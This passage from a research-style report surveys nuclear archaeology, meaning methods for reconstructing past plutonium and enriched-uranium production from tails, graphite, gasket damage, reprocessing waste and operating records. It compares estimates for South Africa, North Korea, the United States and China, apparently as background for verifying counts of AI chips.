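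Most of the margin seems to come from Russia. RECNA, a nuclear-abolition research centre at Nagasaki University, estimates Russia's total production at 1,250 tonnes, with the same margin of 120 tonnes either way. Russia has since diluted 500 tonnes into reactor fuel, and IPFM's *Countries* pages estimate that about 680 tonnes remained at the start of 2024. Because the 500 tonnes were well measured, subtracting them leaves the 120-tonne margin unchanged, so it rises from about 10 percent of what Russia produced to nearly 18 percent of what it still has.

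### Why the tails differ

For enrichment plants, Fetter proposed measuring the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails. The method depends on small differences in mass. Plants enrich uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, whose molecules weigh 352 units if they contain uranium-238, 349 with uranium-235 and 348 with uranium-234. The strength of separation is roughly proportional to the difference in mass from the uranium-238 molecule, which is four units for uranium-234 and three for uranium-235, so uranium-234 separates about a third more strongly. This holds for centrifuges as well as for gaseous diffusion, the older method of pumping the gas through porous barriers.

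A single stage separates very little, so a plant connects many in a chain called a cascade. Each stage passes slightly enriched gas up the chain and slightly depleted gas back down. Mixing gas of different enrichments would undo some of the separation, so engineers design the cascade to give streams the same share of uranium-235 wherever they meet. If uranium had only two isotopes, this matching would leave identical tails whatever the plant was making. Because there are three, engineers who match uranium-235 cannot also match uranium-234. The stages above the feed point carry uranium-234 upward faster than uranium-235, so the gas they return contains too little uranium-234 to match. Bomb-grade uranium needs a much longer upper section than reactor fuel does, so its tails contain less uranium-234.

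### A worked case: one tank of tails

Suppose an inspector samples a tank holding 12 tonnes of tails. The tails contain 0.2 percent uranium-235, and the plant was enriching natural uranium, which has about 54 parts per million of uranium-234 by weight. The middle column below shows the uranium-234 that Fetter calculated for tails left from making each kind of product. The last column shows how much product the plant would have made while filling the tank.

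| Uranium-235 in product | Uranium-234 in tails (parts per million) | Product matching 12 tonnes of tails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 7.19 | 2,680 kg |
| 4 percent | 7.02 | 1,860 kg |
| 20 percent | 6.52 | 318 kg |
| 80 percent | 6.410 | 77 kg |
| 90 percent | 6.405 | 69 kg |

The masses follow from the fact that a plant neither creates nor destroys uranium. If P is the mass of product, T the mass of tails, and xF, xP and xT are the shares of uranium-235 in feed, product and tails, then

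P/T = (xF − xT) / (xP − xF)

For 90 percent product this is (0.711 − 0.2) / (90 − 0.711), or 0.0057, which gives 69 kilograms for 12,000 kilograms of tails.

If the owner declared that the tank came from making 4 percent reactor fuel, the inspector should find 7.02 parts per million. A reading of 6.41 would be 9 percent too low. Sharp (*Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, 2013) expects good mass spectrometers to measure the ratio to within 0.1 percent or better, so the inspector would have little trouble detecting the false declaration.

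The table also shows why the mass of bomb-grade product is harder to estimate than its broad enrichment level. As product enrichment rises from 80 to 90 percent, the uranium-234 in the tails changes by only 0.08 percent, less than the laboratory error, while the product mass falls from 77 to 69 kilograms. Sharp calculates that measurements accurate to 0.1 percent give an error in product mass of 13 percent at 90 percent enrichment, compared with 1 percent at 4 percent enrichment.

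### When nobody knows the feed

These figures assume that the inspector knows how much uranium-234 went into the plant, but the share in natural uranium varies from mine to mine. Uranium-238 decays into uranium-234 by way of thorium and protactinium, and water can carry these two elements out of the ore before they decay. Sharp cites an official range of 50 to 59 atoms of uranium-234 per million, and a later study of ore samples that found a narrower range of 51 to 54.

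How reliably tails show what a plant produced depends on which range is right. The uranium-234 in the tails is proportional to that in the feed. The official range spans 18 percent, about twice the gap between tails from reactor fuel and tails from bomb material, so switching mines could look like switching products. The narrower range spans 6 percent, too little to hide the difference. In Sharp's simulation, an inspector had to assume a feed composition and decide whether each of 5,000 sets of tails came from making 4 percent or 93 percent enriched uranium. With the narrower range, the inspector was always right. With the official range, about a quarter of possible feeds led the inspector to mistake 4 percent product for 93 percent, and about a quarter led to the opposite mistake.

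The problem arose in South Africa, where the Y-Plant at Valindaba made both reactor fuel and bomb material between 1979 and 1990. IAEA inspectors spent nearly two years trying to reconstruct its output. In 1980 more than 20 South African mines produced 6,000 tons of uranium, and the plant took in 200 tons of uranium hexafluoride made from it. The exact mixture of uranium from different mines in that feed is probably impossible to recover. But inspectors could work backwards from a sample of the product to the feed if they could match the sample to its tails by dating both.

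Dating works because uranium leaves the cascade free of its decay products, such as protactinium-231 from uranium-235, which then accumulate at a known rate. Sharp estimates that inspectors could date the average contents of a tank from a 20-year-old programme to within about a week, although nobody had yet developed a way of drawing a sample from a tank that reliably includes the decay products. Enriched product is harder to date, because converting it to metal or oxide can remove the decay products and reset its measured age.

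The quantity of tails provides a separate check on whether a plant made bomb-grade uranium. A plant can do only a limited amount of separating work each year. Bomb-grade uranium takes more of that work per kilogram of feed, so a plant that makes it leaves less tails per year. In Sharp's simulation, an inspector who knew the plant's capacity to within 10 percent, and the tails exactly, could always distinguish uranium enriched to 4 percent from uranium enriched to 93 percent. When the tails estimate also had a 10 percent error, the two cases overlapped. To detect bomb-grade production 95 percent of the time with 5 percent false alarms, the inspector would need to know the annual tails to within about 5 percent.

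Sharp thinks that is possible for some plants, but concedes that an outsider could probably never work out a plant's capacity to within 10 percent, because the design details are secret. At best, inspectors could confirm that a declared capacity fits all the surviving records. If the feed remains unknown, inspectors cannot calculate the mass of bomb-grade product from the tails alone. They can only check whether the declared mass is consistent with the tails, their dates and the capacity.

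### How an owner could defeat the check

Sharp considered a plant like South Africa's that had secretly kept about 55 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, roughly a year's output. If the operators deleted that year from the records but left the tails in place, the deception would fail immediately, because the tails would date from the missing year and contain too little uranium-234.

Hiding the tails would leave a gap in the dates. The owner could say that the plant was idle, but would then have to falsify its electricity and feed records and hope that none of its many employees contradicted this. Claiming a year of reactor fuel production would require smaller changes to the records, but several tons of fuel would be missing along with the tails. The owner could also claim to have made 45 percent uranium for a research reactor. That claim would require about 100 kilograms, but South Africa had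 probably made only about 70 kilograms for its research reactor in total.

Two methods of cheating are much harder to detect. An owner could remove a little product and a matching share of the tails from each year's production. Uncertainty about the plant's capacity limits how much the owner can hide. For South Africa, Sharp puts the limit at about 5 kilograms a year for seven years, well short of 55 kilograms, but a larger programme could hide more. The owner could also blend tails to disguise their origin. By Fetter's figures, mixing two parts of tails from 93 percent product with one part from 1 percent product gives roughly 7.03 parts per million of uranium-234, almost exactly the value for tails from making 4 percent reactor fuel. Dating would expose the mixture if the tails used to dilute it were much younger. Sharp thinks inspectors would find it very difficult to detect if those tails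 came from the same period and from another, undeclared plant.

Connick and colleagues are more dismissive of the whole approach, which they say is trivially easy to defeat by hiding waste containers. That is too strong for a small plant with dated tanks, because the owner would struggle to explain missing ones. The tails can therefore support an accusation, but inspectors could not work out from an unexplained gap how much uranium the owner made, so they would still lack a number for the baseline.

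### Why the largest stocks are out of reach

Tails analysis works best for programmes with the least uranium to find. It is harder to apply to the American programme, which fed its Portsmouth and Oak Ridge plants with uranium already partly enriched at Paducah. Paducah itself often took in uranium that had been through a reactor. Plants also sometimes withdrew more than one product at once, which gives the tails an intermediate composition that fits several different histories.

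The United States and Russia have also used up much of the evidence. Tails still contain some uranium-235, and operators have put them through the plants again to extract it. By 2013 the United States had re-enriched more than half of the relevant tails at Paducah, often after mixing tails from different sources. Munitions may have used up to another 10 percent of the American total. In 2008 the country finished two plants to convert its remaining half a million tons into a more stable oxide, which will probably destroy the evidence needed to date the tails. Sharp expected measurements on American tails to become nearly impossible within 20 years. He knew of no plans to convert Russian tails, but thought that re-enrichment had probably gone further there.

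The scale of the tails offers some protection against deliberate concealment. Fetter calculated that hiding the tails from 10 percent of American production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium. The owner of the American tails, however, had a use for them and was not trying to hide them.

### Radiation damage in plastic seals

Because tails are so easily lost, researchers have looked for evidence in the equipment. Two American government laboratories searched for a reliable alternative in 1993 and did not find one. Twenty years later PNNL, the laboratory that developed the graphite method, proposed six schemes that involved analysing corrosion layers inside a plant. Connick and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that such layers need very delicate handling and vary with temperature and water vapour, and proposed using plastic instead.

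Pipes in enrichment plants can have gaskets (seals) of PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon, because the uranium gas corrodes most other materials. Uranium atoms in the gas occasionally decay and emit an alpha particle, a fast helium nucleus that travels about 20 micrometres into the plastic and permanently breaks the long molecular chains there. Shorter chains crystallise more readily, so damaged PTFE gives off more heat when it solidifies after melting, and a calorimeter can measure that heat. Most of the damage comes from uranium-234, which decays far faster than the other isotopes. In the team's model, it makes up only about 1 percent of weapons-grade uranium but emits 97 percent of the alpha particles. The dose therefore rises steeply with enrichment.

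To imitate this, the team fired helium ions from an accelerator at PTFE film 50 micrometres thick, using doses of 1 to 10 kilograys, about a hundredth of the dose that severely degrades the plastic. It then fitted a curve to the results to estimate how much heat the film would release after a year in a centrifuge plant. Undamaged film released 18.9 joules per gram. A year of enriching uranium to 5 percent would raise this to 20.5, a year at 20 percent to 22.9, and a year at 90 percent to 27.3. With 10 to 20 measurements at each dose, the differences were far too large to be due to chance.

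A single gasket is not enough to determine what a plant made, because a small quantity of highly enriched uranium could cause the same damage as a large quantity of low-enriched uranium. To give the same dose, the plant would have to make about 280 times as much uranium enriched to 5 percent as uranium enriched to 90 percent, and that much reactor fuel should be easy to find if it exists. Gaskets from different points in the cascade would also help distinguish the two cases, because the gas has a different enrichment at each point.

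The team also cut irradiated film into slices about a micrometre thick and measured them in sequence. Slices from the damaged layer released around 30 joules per gram and deeper ones around 12, and the change came at roughly the depth a simulation had predicted. Both values are lower than in the main experiment because the instrument cools the slices much faster. The deeper plastic serves as an undamaged control from the same gasket. The depth pattern would also help expose an owner who tried to fake a dose with a particle beam, because a beam would leave a different profile from a gas that emits particles in all directions.

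Connick and colleagues claim a sensitivity better than one weapon's worth of uranium. They based this on tests of new film with a beam from one direction, and on a calculated dose for an assumed pipe and gas density. They did not test a gasket from a working plant, where the plastic would have spent years in corrosive gas and received its dose slowly. They acknowledge that how the plastic was made, the surrounding atmosphere and possibly the dose rate affect the result. Inspectors would also need to know the plant's layout, and that the gaskets were original, to convert a dose into kilograms of uranium. The old diffusion plants, which made most of the world's weapons-grade uranium, ran at higher pressure and would give much higher doses. The team suggests that PTFE could still record those doses, but tested only much lower ones.

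### Waste from reprocessing

Plutonium production leaves evidence in the liquid waste from reprocessing as well as in the reactor. This waste contains most of the other elements that the reactor created. Their isotope ratios depend on the burnup of the fuel, the type of reactor, and the time since the fuel left the reactor. For example, europium-155 has a half-life of about five years and europium-153 is stable, so the ratio of europium-155 to europium-153 falls steadily as the waste ages.

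Burnup gives a direct estimate of how much plutonium a core produced. For example, a 50-tonne core taken to a burnup of 0.65 megawatt-days per kilogram releases 32,500 megawatt-days of heat, which corresponds to roughly 32 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA used a simple version of this reasoning in 1992, when it compared North Korea's plutonium with its waste. It is harder to recover the whole production history from a tank in which waste from several cores has mixed.

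Researchers at RWTH Aachen University and later at other German institutes have approached this with Bayesian inference, a method for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. Figueroa and Goettsche, in *Nuclear Archaeology Based On Measurements Of Reprocessing Waste*, designed it so that declarations and records could enter the calculation alongside measurements. The rule is

p(θ | r) ∝ p(r | θ) × p(θ)

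Here θ stands for the unknowns, such as burnup and cooling time, and r for the measured ratios. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values, p(θ), called the prior. A reactor model gives p(r | θ), the probability of the measured ratios for each possible history. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the updated probability of each history.

*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) tested this approach on 600 simulated samples from a reactor like North Korea's, a pressurised-water reactor and a heavy-water reactor. The method had to identify the reactor type and estimate burnup, cooling time, the fuel's initial enrichment and the power density. It misidentified the reactor type in one case and could not decide in another. In 573 cases, all four true values fell inside the method's 95 percent probability intervals. That is close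 to the expected rate, so it is mainly evidence that the method estimates its uncertainty well. The intervals were also much narrower than the starting ranges, which is better evidence that the waste is informative. But the samples were generated and analysed with the same computer models, so the test could not expose errors in those models.

Results were less reliable when the team combined waste from two batches of fuel in varying proportions and tried to recover the burnup and cooling time of each. The method usually succeeded if at least one batch had a high burnup, and mostly failed if both were low. This is a weakness because a state making weapons plutonium normally removes the fuel early, which keeps burnup low. Even in the failed cases, the method could show that the burnup was low.

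Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, addressed the low-burnup problem with a new set of eight isotope ratios that are more sensitive at low burnup. They simulated a North Korean waste tank containing five or six batches. With wide starting ranges, the method found the correct burnup for all five batches. When they deliberately set the ranges too high, the results piled up at the lower limit, which would show an inspector that a declaration was wrong and in which direction. The method could not recover the cooling times.

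They also tested whether waste from the tank could be used to determine if North Korea emptied the reactor in 1989, a long-standing question. They simulated both histories, and in each case the model with the right number of batches fitted better. The plutonium estimate was 79 ± 2 kilograms without a 1989 discharge and 83 ± 3 kilograms with one.

Those margins make the method look more precise than it is. The estimate before any measurement was already 81 kilograms, give or take 3, so the simulated waste narrowed it only slightly. That starting range was narrow because the calculation let each core's burnup vary independently, so the errors partly cancelled, whereas a wrong assumption about the reactor's power would shift every core the same way. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, working from the same public history, gave a margin of 9.9 kilograms. The simulation also assumed that the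 operator had reprocessed every core completely and put all the waste in one tank. A state that kept the waste from a secret batch elsewhere would leave inspectors with a sample that was consistent but incomplete.

Tests on real material have only just begun. DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), the programme of a session at a German Physical Society conference, includes a talk by Benjamin Jung on the method, which he calls the Bayesian Reprocessing Waste Analysis Method. He reports that it correctly reconstructed the operating parameters of one Magnox-type reactor and one pressurised-water reactor from measured spent-fuel compositions in the SFCOMPO database. He describes this as the first steps towards validation and gives no error figures in the abstract. Spent fuel from a known reactor is also an easier test than a tank of decades-old mixed waste.

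### Accuracy depends on what is left

The nuclear methods estimate different things and have been tested to different degrees, so the field has no single level of accuracy that a late count of AI chips could aim for.

| Remains | What inspectors can estimate | Accuracy | Best test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor graphite | Lifetime plutonium | 3.4 to 8.4 percent, depending on fuel history | Blind test on a full-sized reactor |
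| Tails, feed known | Mass of enriched product | 1 percent for reactor fuel, 13 percent for bomb-grade | Calculation |
| Tails, feed unknown | Reactor fuel or bomb-grade | No figure for mass | Simulation |
| PTFE gaskets | Radiation dose, and from it enrichment | Separates 5, 20 and 90 percent in the laboratory | Accelerator test on new film |
| Reprocessing waste | Burnup, and from it plutonium | 2 to 4 percent, with most uncertainties left out | Two reactors, from measured spent fuel |

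The margins on national estimates vary just as much. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives margins for military plutonium in 2025 that range from about 9 percent for Russia (88 ± 8 tonnes) to about 34 percent for Pakistan (0.62 ± 0.21 tonnes). Its figure for Israel is 0.87 ± 0.1 tonnes, but could be as high as 1.15 tonnes if Israel did not also use its reactor to make tritium. Uncertainty about how the reactor ran therefore affects the estimate more than the stated margin does.

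Better instruments would not remove most of these differences. In a small programme with one plant, surviving tails and a cooperative owner, inspectors could probably establish what the plant made. For Russian uranium, which dominates the world total, the tails have probably lost much of their value as evidence. Outsiders still estimate Russian production with a stated margin of about 10 percent, so an estimate may be useful even without good physical remains. However, the margin is the estimators' own judgement, and Russia has published no total to check it against.

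## How much do operating records add, and what if they are missing or false?

Where the tails are no longer available, as is probably the case for much of Russia's uranium, an estimate has to rest on documents and recollections. The useful documents are logbooks, power readings, fuel shipping papers and waste ledgers. Investigators of four weapons programmes have had very different amounts of this evidence, and the errors remaining in their estimates differ just as much.

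### South Africa: full records, badly measured waste

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after building and scrapping a small arsenal, and had to declare all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors checked the declaration in 1992 and 1993. Göttsche thinks this may be the fullest reconstruction of a past programme so far (*Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*). South Africa gave the inspectors thousands of pages of operating documents, although no rule obliges a state to disclose details of its past activities.

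The inspectors used the documents to calculate how much highly enriched uranium South Africa should have, and compared this with the amount it showed them. The uranium-235 in the product should equal the amount in the feed minus the amount in the tails. This is a small difference between two large quantities, so it is sensitive to small errors in either. For every 1,000 tonnes of tails, an error of 0.05 percentage points in their uranium-235 content changes the calculated product by 500 kilograms of uranium-235.

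South Africa had only limited knowledge of the uranium-235 in its waste. It calculated the resulting uncertainty as plus or minus 526 kilograms, with 95 percent confidence. Sharp used a figure of about 55 kilograms a year for the plant's bomb-grade output. At that rate, 526 kilograms is nearly ten years of production, and the plant ran for eleven.

According to South Africa, the gap between the expected and the measured stock was less than a fifth of that uncertainty, or under about 105 kilograms. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared stock was consistent with the plant's history, but it could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more. This consistency is weak evidence because the margin was so wide that a hidden 100 kilograms, enough for at least six weapons at 12 to 15 kilograms each, would have passed the same test.

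Inspectors had measured isotopes in some of the tails early on, and the American analyst Thomas Cochran argued that more accurate measurements would shrink the uncertainty. Better measurements eventually allowed inspectors to state that they had accounted for all the highly enriched uranium, but only after several years spent fully measuring the various wastes. South Africa also opened its records of the uranium parts in its weapons, which helped the IAEA satisfy itself that no further warheads existed. Inspectors learned from the records what to look for and where, but could not get from them a number that the operators had never measured well.

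### North Korea: 18,000 pages and no samples

In 2008 North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of records to support its declaration of how much plutonium it had made. This was during the Six Party Talks, in which the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia negotiated over its weapons programme. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) quotes the American verification plan of the time, which asked for full access to records, including originals. The Americans also wanted sampling, but the talks stalled without it.

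The handover showed that North Korea had kept, or could at least produce, a large operating record, but not that the record was true. Reistad and colleagues found that little is publicly known about the review's results, and outside analysts still cannot say whether the operators emptied the Yongbyon reactor in 1989.

IAEA inspectors in 1992, by contrast, had samples but few records. A few isotope measurements on reprocessing waste showed that North Korea's first declaration was wrong, but not what the true history was. The extra plutonium could have come from more of the reactor's fuel, from a nearby Soviet-supplied research reactor, or from both, and the IAEA never fully reconstructed what had happened. Analysts with thousands of pages of records and no samples could neither refute a declaration nor correct it. Having both would have been much more useful, because a trustworthy fuel history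 cuts the error of the graphite method from around 8 percent to 3 or 4.

Even a perfect plutonium account would have left most of the uncertainty about North Korea's arsenal. Göttsche starts from very rough stocks of 35 kilograms of plutonium, with a 10 percent error, and 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, with a 20 percent error. At 5 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead, the overall uncertainty is about seven warheads, and uranium accounts for six of them.

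### The United States: a state auditing itself

In 1996 the US government published an account of its plutonium since 1944. One chapter, the Department of Energy's *DOE Facilities*, puts the total produced and acquired by September 1994 at 111.4 tonnes. Another, *Plutonium Removals*, gives a cumulative inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes, which is 2.5 percent of the total and enough for about 700 weapons at 4 kilograms each. The department made the account balance on paper by listing this difference as a removal, alongside the plutonium used in nuclear tests.

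According to the department, 68 percent of the difference, or about 1.9 tonnes, arose before the late 1960s. In those years operators used cruder reactor calculations to estimate how much plutonium was in the fuel, so some of the missing material may never have existed. Instruments were also poorer. Plutonium stuck to the insides of pipes and tanks, took many chemical forms that were hard to measure, and escaped in spills that nobody measured. Clerks also made recording and rounding errors.

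By 2009 the difference had fallen slightly, to 2.4 tonnes. An official statement carried by Inside Defense attributes the drop to material that workers recovered while emptying and closing buildings at Hanford and at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado.

The waste figures were less reliable than the production figures. The Department of Energy had two totals for plutonium in waste, 3.4 tonnes in its security accounts and 3.9 tonnes in its environmental and safety accounts. Sites began reporting such waste in detail only in the early 1970s.

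Later assessments put 12.7 tonnes of plutonium in the waste. The original estimate accounts for 3.4 tonnes and reclassified material for another 3.7, which leaves 5.6 tonnes that the books had not recorded there, twice the inventory difference. Even if all the plutonium in the inventory difference went into the waste, the production records would leave about 3 tonnes unexplained. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* therefore suggests that the United States made between 0.4 and 3 tonnes more than it had estimated. The waste estimates could be wrong instead, but either way an honest government with access to its own archives, staff and plutonium could not resolve the question from its records.

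Britain had similar trouble. Its Ministry of Defence found that staff had destroyed a considerable number of early records, and that some surviving entries were rounded or lacked units of mass. Göttsche observes that none of the published declarations mentions nuclear archaeology, although the United States had been developing the graphite method since 1993. The United States could presumably still check its reactor figures that way, since operating records reportedly survive for many, perhaps all, of its production reactors.

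### China: estimates from outside

China has never disclosed how much military plutonium it holds, how powerful its production reactors were or exactly how it ran them. Outsiders know that it had two such reactors, both with graphite cores. One was at the 404 Plant in Gansu province, which started in 1966, and the other at the 821 Plant in Sichuan, which started in 1973. The calculation is simple:

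plutonium per year = thermal power × days of operation × about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day

A 600-megawatt reactor running for 80 percent of the year would make 600 × 292 × 0.9 grams of plutonium, or about 158 kilograms. Estimators mostly disagree about the formula's inputs.

Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, drew on an official Chinese history, technical articles, and memoirs and blogs by people who had worked at the plants. One writer recalled that the minister in charge wanted the output of "2.5 reactors" from the two reactors at the 404 and 821 Plants. Other recollections put the 404 Plant's output at 1.2 times its design level and the 821 Plant's at 1.3 times. Because these add up to 2.5, Zhang inferred that both reactors had the same design power, which a 1990 Chinese article gave as 600 megawatts. In 2011 he had assumed 250. The change helped to raise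 his estimate of the plutonium stock from 1.8 ± 0.5 tonnes to 2.9 ± 0.6, and the two ranges meet only at 2.3 tonnes. His 2011 margin covered the uncertainty within one set of assumptions, but the largest error was in the assumptions themselves.

Zhang also assumed that production halved from 1980, when China turned its nuclear industry towards civilian work, and that the 821 reactor closed in 1984. Swegle and Yeaw (2021), in *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, found no firm confirmation of the halving, and found two Chinese accounts that date the end of military work at the 821 Plant to 1987 or 1988. They assumed instead that both reactors ran at their 1979 peak until closure, and that the 821 reactor closed at the end of 1987. These changes raised the plutonium estimate by about 660 kilograms for one plant and almost 1,200 for the other. Swegle and Yeaw present the result as an upper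 limit, and concede that the later dates may refer to the reprocessing plant, which could have kept working after the reactor stopped.

Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, and Tatiana Anichkina made a third estimate, based largely on conversations with unnamed Russian scientists.

| Estimate | 404 Plant (kg) | 821 Plant (kg) | Total produced (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 2,000 | 1,450 | 3,450 |
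| Swegle and Yeaw | 2,600 | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| Esin and Anichkina | 1,800 | 4,500 to 7,400 | 6,300 to 9,200 |

The formula casts doubt on the Russian figures. Esin and Anichkina's informants said the 821 reactor ran at 850 megawatts and produced 280 kilograms a year. Swegle and Yeaw point out that at 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, the reactor would have to run 365 days a year, without stopping for maintenance or refuelling. It is also unclear how the informants could have known. They said they had taken part in Soviet assistance to China, but Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, nine years before construction of the 821 Plant began.

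The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* compares eight estimates of the stock, all made since 1996. After it adjusts Swegle and Yeaw's total for tests, tritium production and processing losses, the central values run from 1.8 to 4.7 tonnes. Changing one input can shift a result by as much as 2 tonnes, and differences in assumed reactor power account for most of the spread. The institute also says some estimators assume, without evidence, that the reactors ran for a high share of the year. It averages the estimates to 3.0 tonnes, or 3.35 without the two lowest. But the estimates are not independent, because Swegle and Yeaw started from Zhang's figures, so the average gives some of the same evidence extra weight.

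An uncertainty of this size affects policy. The US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030 and thinks it will probably need new plutonium to keep expanding. By the institute's calculation, 3.35 tonnes would be enough for 558 to 1,675 weapons, depending on whether each uses 6 kilograms or 2. The existing stock might therefore be ample or well short of what China needs.

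Physical evidence could probably settle this dispute, because both reactors have graphite cores. Zhang's total and Swegle and Yeaw's differ by 50 percent, which is many times the error of the graphite method, even allowing for the neutrons that China used to make tritium. Satellite images are no substitute for measuring the graphite. The institute examined 19 thermal images of the 821 Plant from 2014 to 2024 and found heat at the reactor in all of them, faintly in one, but could not tell whether the reactor was running, ready to restart, or only giving off heat from its old graphite.

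### How to catch a forged record

Reistad and colleagues proposed treating operating records as evidence that experts can test, which they call document-based nuclear archaeology. They tried it on JEEP II, a two-megawatt research reactor in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018 and was never part of a weapons programme. The reactor suited a first trial because its core and fuel design never changed and all its spent fuel is still on site, where it could be measured.

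The archive held handwritten logbooks for the whole life of the reactor, with entries at least once an hour while it ran. Chart recorders had also traced sensor readings onto paper, using roughly 700 metres a year. About 75 rolls survived, although their shelves were labelled with an instruction to discard them after five years. Digital recorders gradually replaced the charts from the early 2000s. The team needed a long-serving staff member's help to understand some entries.

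They chose a week in early 2010 and compared two sensors that measure different physical quantities. A paper trace recorded how much the cooling water warmed in the core (6.15 degrees at full power). A digital file recorded the current in a radiation detector beside the reactor, which rises and falls with the rate of fission. Both records showed the same six shutdowns on 6 February. The reactor delivered 67.1 percent of its maximum energy that day and 9.36 megawatt-days over the week. For a reactor that makes plutonium, an analyst could add up the weekly energy between refuellings and use the total to calculate how much plutonium it had made.

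A forger who wanted to invent a shutdown or hide a period of operation would have to change the paper trace, the digital file and the handwritten log so that all three still agreed. The team concluded that such records are hard to fake, but they did not plant a forgery and ask colleagues to find it, so nobody knows how often comparing the records would expose one. Staff with the original recorders, spare paper and plenty of time would have a better chance of forging the records convincingly than an outsider.

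Laboratories that examine disputed wills and cheques have tools for checking paper records. Paper is difficult to date directly, and a forger could use old unused stock. Ink is more promising because some dyes and solvents were sold only in certain years. Ink also degrades with age, although at a rate that depends on storage conditions. Infrared or ultraviolet light can reveal altered entries. Writing on a page leaves faint impressions on up to seven sheets beneath it, and specialists can detect these in documents up to 60 years old. In a logbook, the impressions show the order in which the pages were written, so they could expose a page inserted later.

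Digital files need protection in advance. The team published a cryptographic hash of one data file, a short string calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, the string no longer matches. A match proves that the file is the one the team saw in July 2021, but not what happened to it in the preceding eleven years.

Reistad and colleagues ask why a government would bother to forge records when it could claim to have lost them. Selective loss is probably a more serious problem than forgery, because honest owners also have gaps in their archives. Britain destroyed records, apparently without intending to deceive, and staff following the label on the Norwegian shelf would have routinely discarded its contents. A gap is therefore a reason to look elsewhere for the missing years, but cannot by itself show that the owner is hiding something.

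Investigators can look for records in the archives of the other party to a transaction. *Reconstructing the History of Nuclear Programs* (Glaser, 2019) uses an American example to explore how modelling and records could be combined. In February 1969 a commercial plant at West Valley, New York, reprocessed 48.9 tonnes of spent uranium fuel from a reactor at Hanford. The paperwork listed an estimated 102.5 kilograms of plutonium in the fuel, but the plant recovered 90.2. The missing 12.3 kilograms, 12 percent of the estimate, corresponds to about 5.8 tonnes of fuel.

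Over its whole operation, the plant received an estimated 1,983.7 kilograms of plutonium and recovered 1,925.6, a shortfall of 2.9 percent. It recovered more from several batches than the paperwork had predicted. Because the estimates of what arrived were uncertain, the February shortfall could mean that somebody overestimated the plutonium in the fuel, that plutonium went into the waste, or that it went somewhere else. A simulation of the reactor, based on its operating records, could test the initial estimate, and a measurement of the waste could show whether the missing plutonium was there. Glaser also planned to use a simulator called Cyclus to build synthetic histories of whole nuclear programmes, some with a hidden military part. Without the plant's own figure, nobody would have known about the February shortfall. Chip sales create similar paired records, as long as both seller and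 buyer keep them.

### Combining records with measurements

Göttsche proposed in 2024 that investigators analyse the declaration, the operating records, measurements of surviving material, and samples from reactors and waste in one calculation instead of separately. He wanted this "integrated approach" to make it difficult for a state to falsify its history on a large scale without contradicting some of the evidence.

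He illustrated this with an invented state that declares a single production run in a heavy-water reactor, ten years ago. It took the fuel to a burnup of 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram, which gives plutonium with 92 percent plutonium-239, slightly below weapons grade. The state has hidden an earlier run, 30 years ago, which stopped at 0.8 megawatt-days per kilogram and gave 96 percent. It put the waste from both runs in one tank, so an inspector who takes a sample measures a mixture:

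y = α × y(declared) + (1 − α) × y(hidden)

Here y is the amount of each isotope and α is the declared run's share of the waste, 40 percent in this case. The inspector has to find α and the burnup and age of each run. Göttsche used caesium-137, strontium-90, europium-154, molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142. The last two are stable and help to fix the burnup, while the others decay at different speeds. About 45 percent of the europium and 79 percent of the caesium remain after ten years, and about 9 percent and half remain after 30 years. No single run of any age would leave quite the same pattern as the mixture.

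The calculation was Bayesian, like the waste analysis by Jung and colleagues, and allowed for a 5 percent error in each measurement. In one version the inspector knew almost nothing and considered any burnup up to 3 megawatt-days per kilogram and any age up to 50 years. In the other the inspector accepted the state's account of the declared run, within narrow limits. Both versions recovered all five values, including those of the hidden run. Accepting the state's account reduced the uncertainty about the hidden run by roughly 30 to 50 percent. The account left out that run, but what it said about the declared run was true and removed two of the unknowns.

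This advantage depends on the declared part being true. If an inspector accepted a false burnup within narrow limits, the error would carry over into the estimate of the hidden run, so it would be sensible to try the wide limits first and see whether the declaration fits. The example was also easy because the inspector knew the reactor's design and that there had been two runs, and because Göttsche calculated the "measurements" with the same kind of model he then used to interpret them. The method might have failed if both burnups had been lower, as it mostly did in the tests by Jung and colleagues, and it would have failed if the hidden run's waste had gone into a separate tank.

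Göttsche expects the full set of methods to need at least another decade of development. He also wants equivalent methods for plutonium that leaves the stock.

### When records are enough

Records can be enough on their own if someone measured the quantity properly at the time and someone other than the owner holds a copy. The records of the West Valley shipments come close to meeting both conditions. The American national account meets neither for its early decades. Its 2.8-tonne gap is tolerable mainly because the United States was counting for its own purposes. A rival government could not have told an old measurement error from a hidden reserve.

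Disputes about whether records are complete require physical evidence. Comparing documents can reveal contradictions, but Fetter worried about a consistent false history written by people who knew the plant, which comparison would not detect. It would also miss a facility that appears in none of the documents. South Africa's case shows that an honest owner may need physical evidence too. Its records could not prove that it had hidden nothing until somebody measured the waste.

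A few measurements can disprove a declaration, as they did in North Korea in 1992, but investigators usually need operating records to convert a measurement into kilograms. If inspectors copy those records and publish their hashes before drilling any graphite or opening any tank, the owner can't adjust them afterwards to fit the samples.

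## What physical evidence do AI chips and data centres leave?

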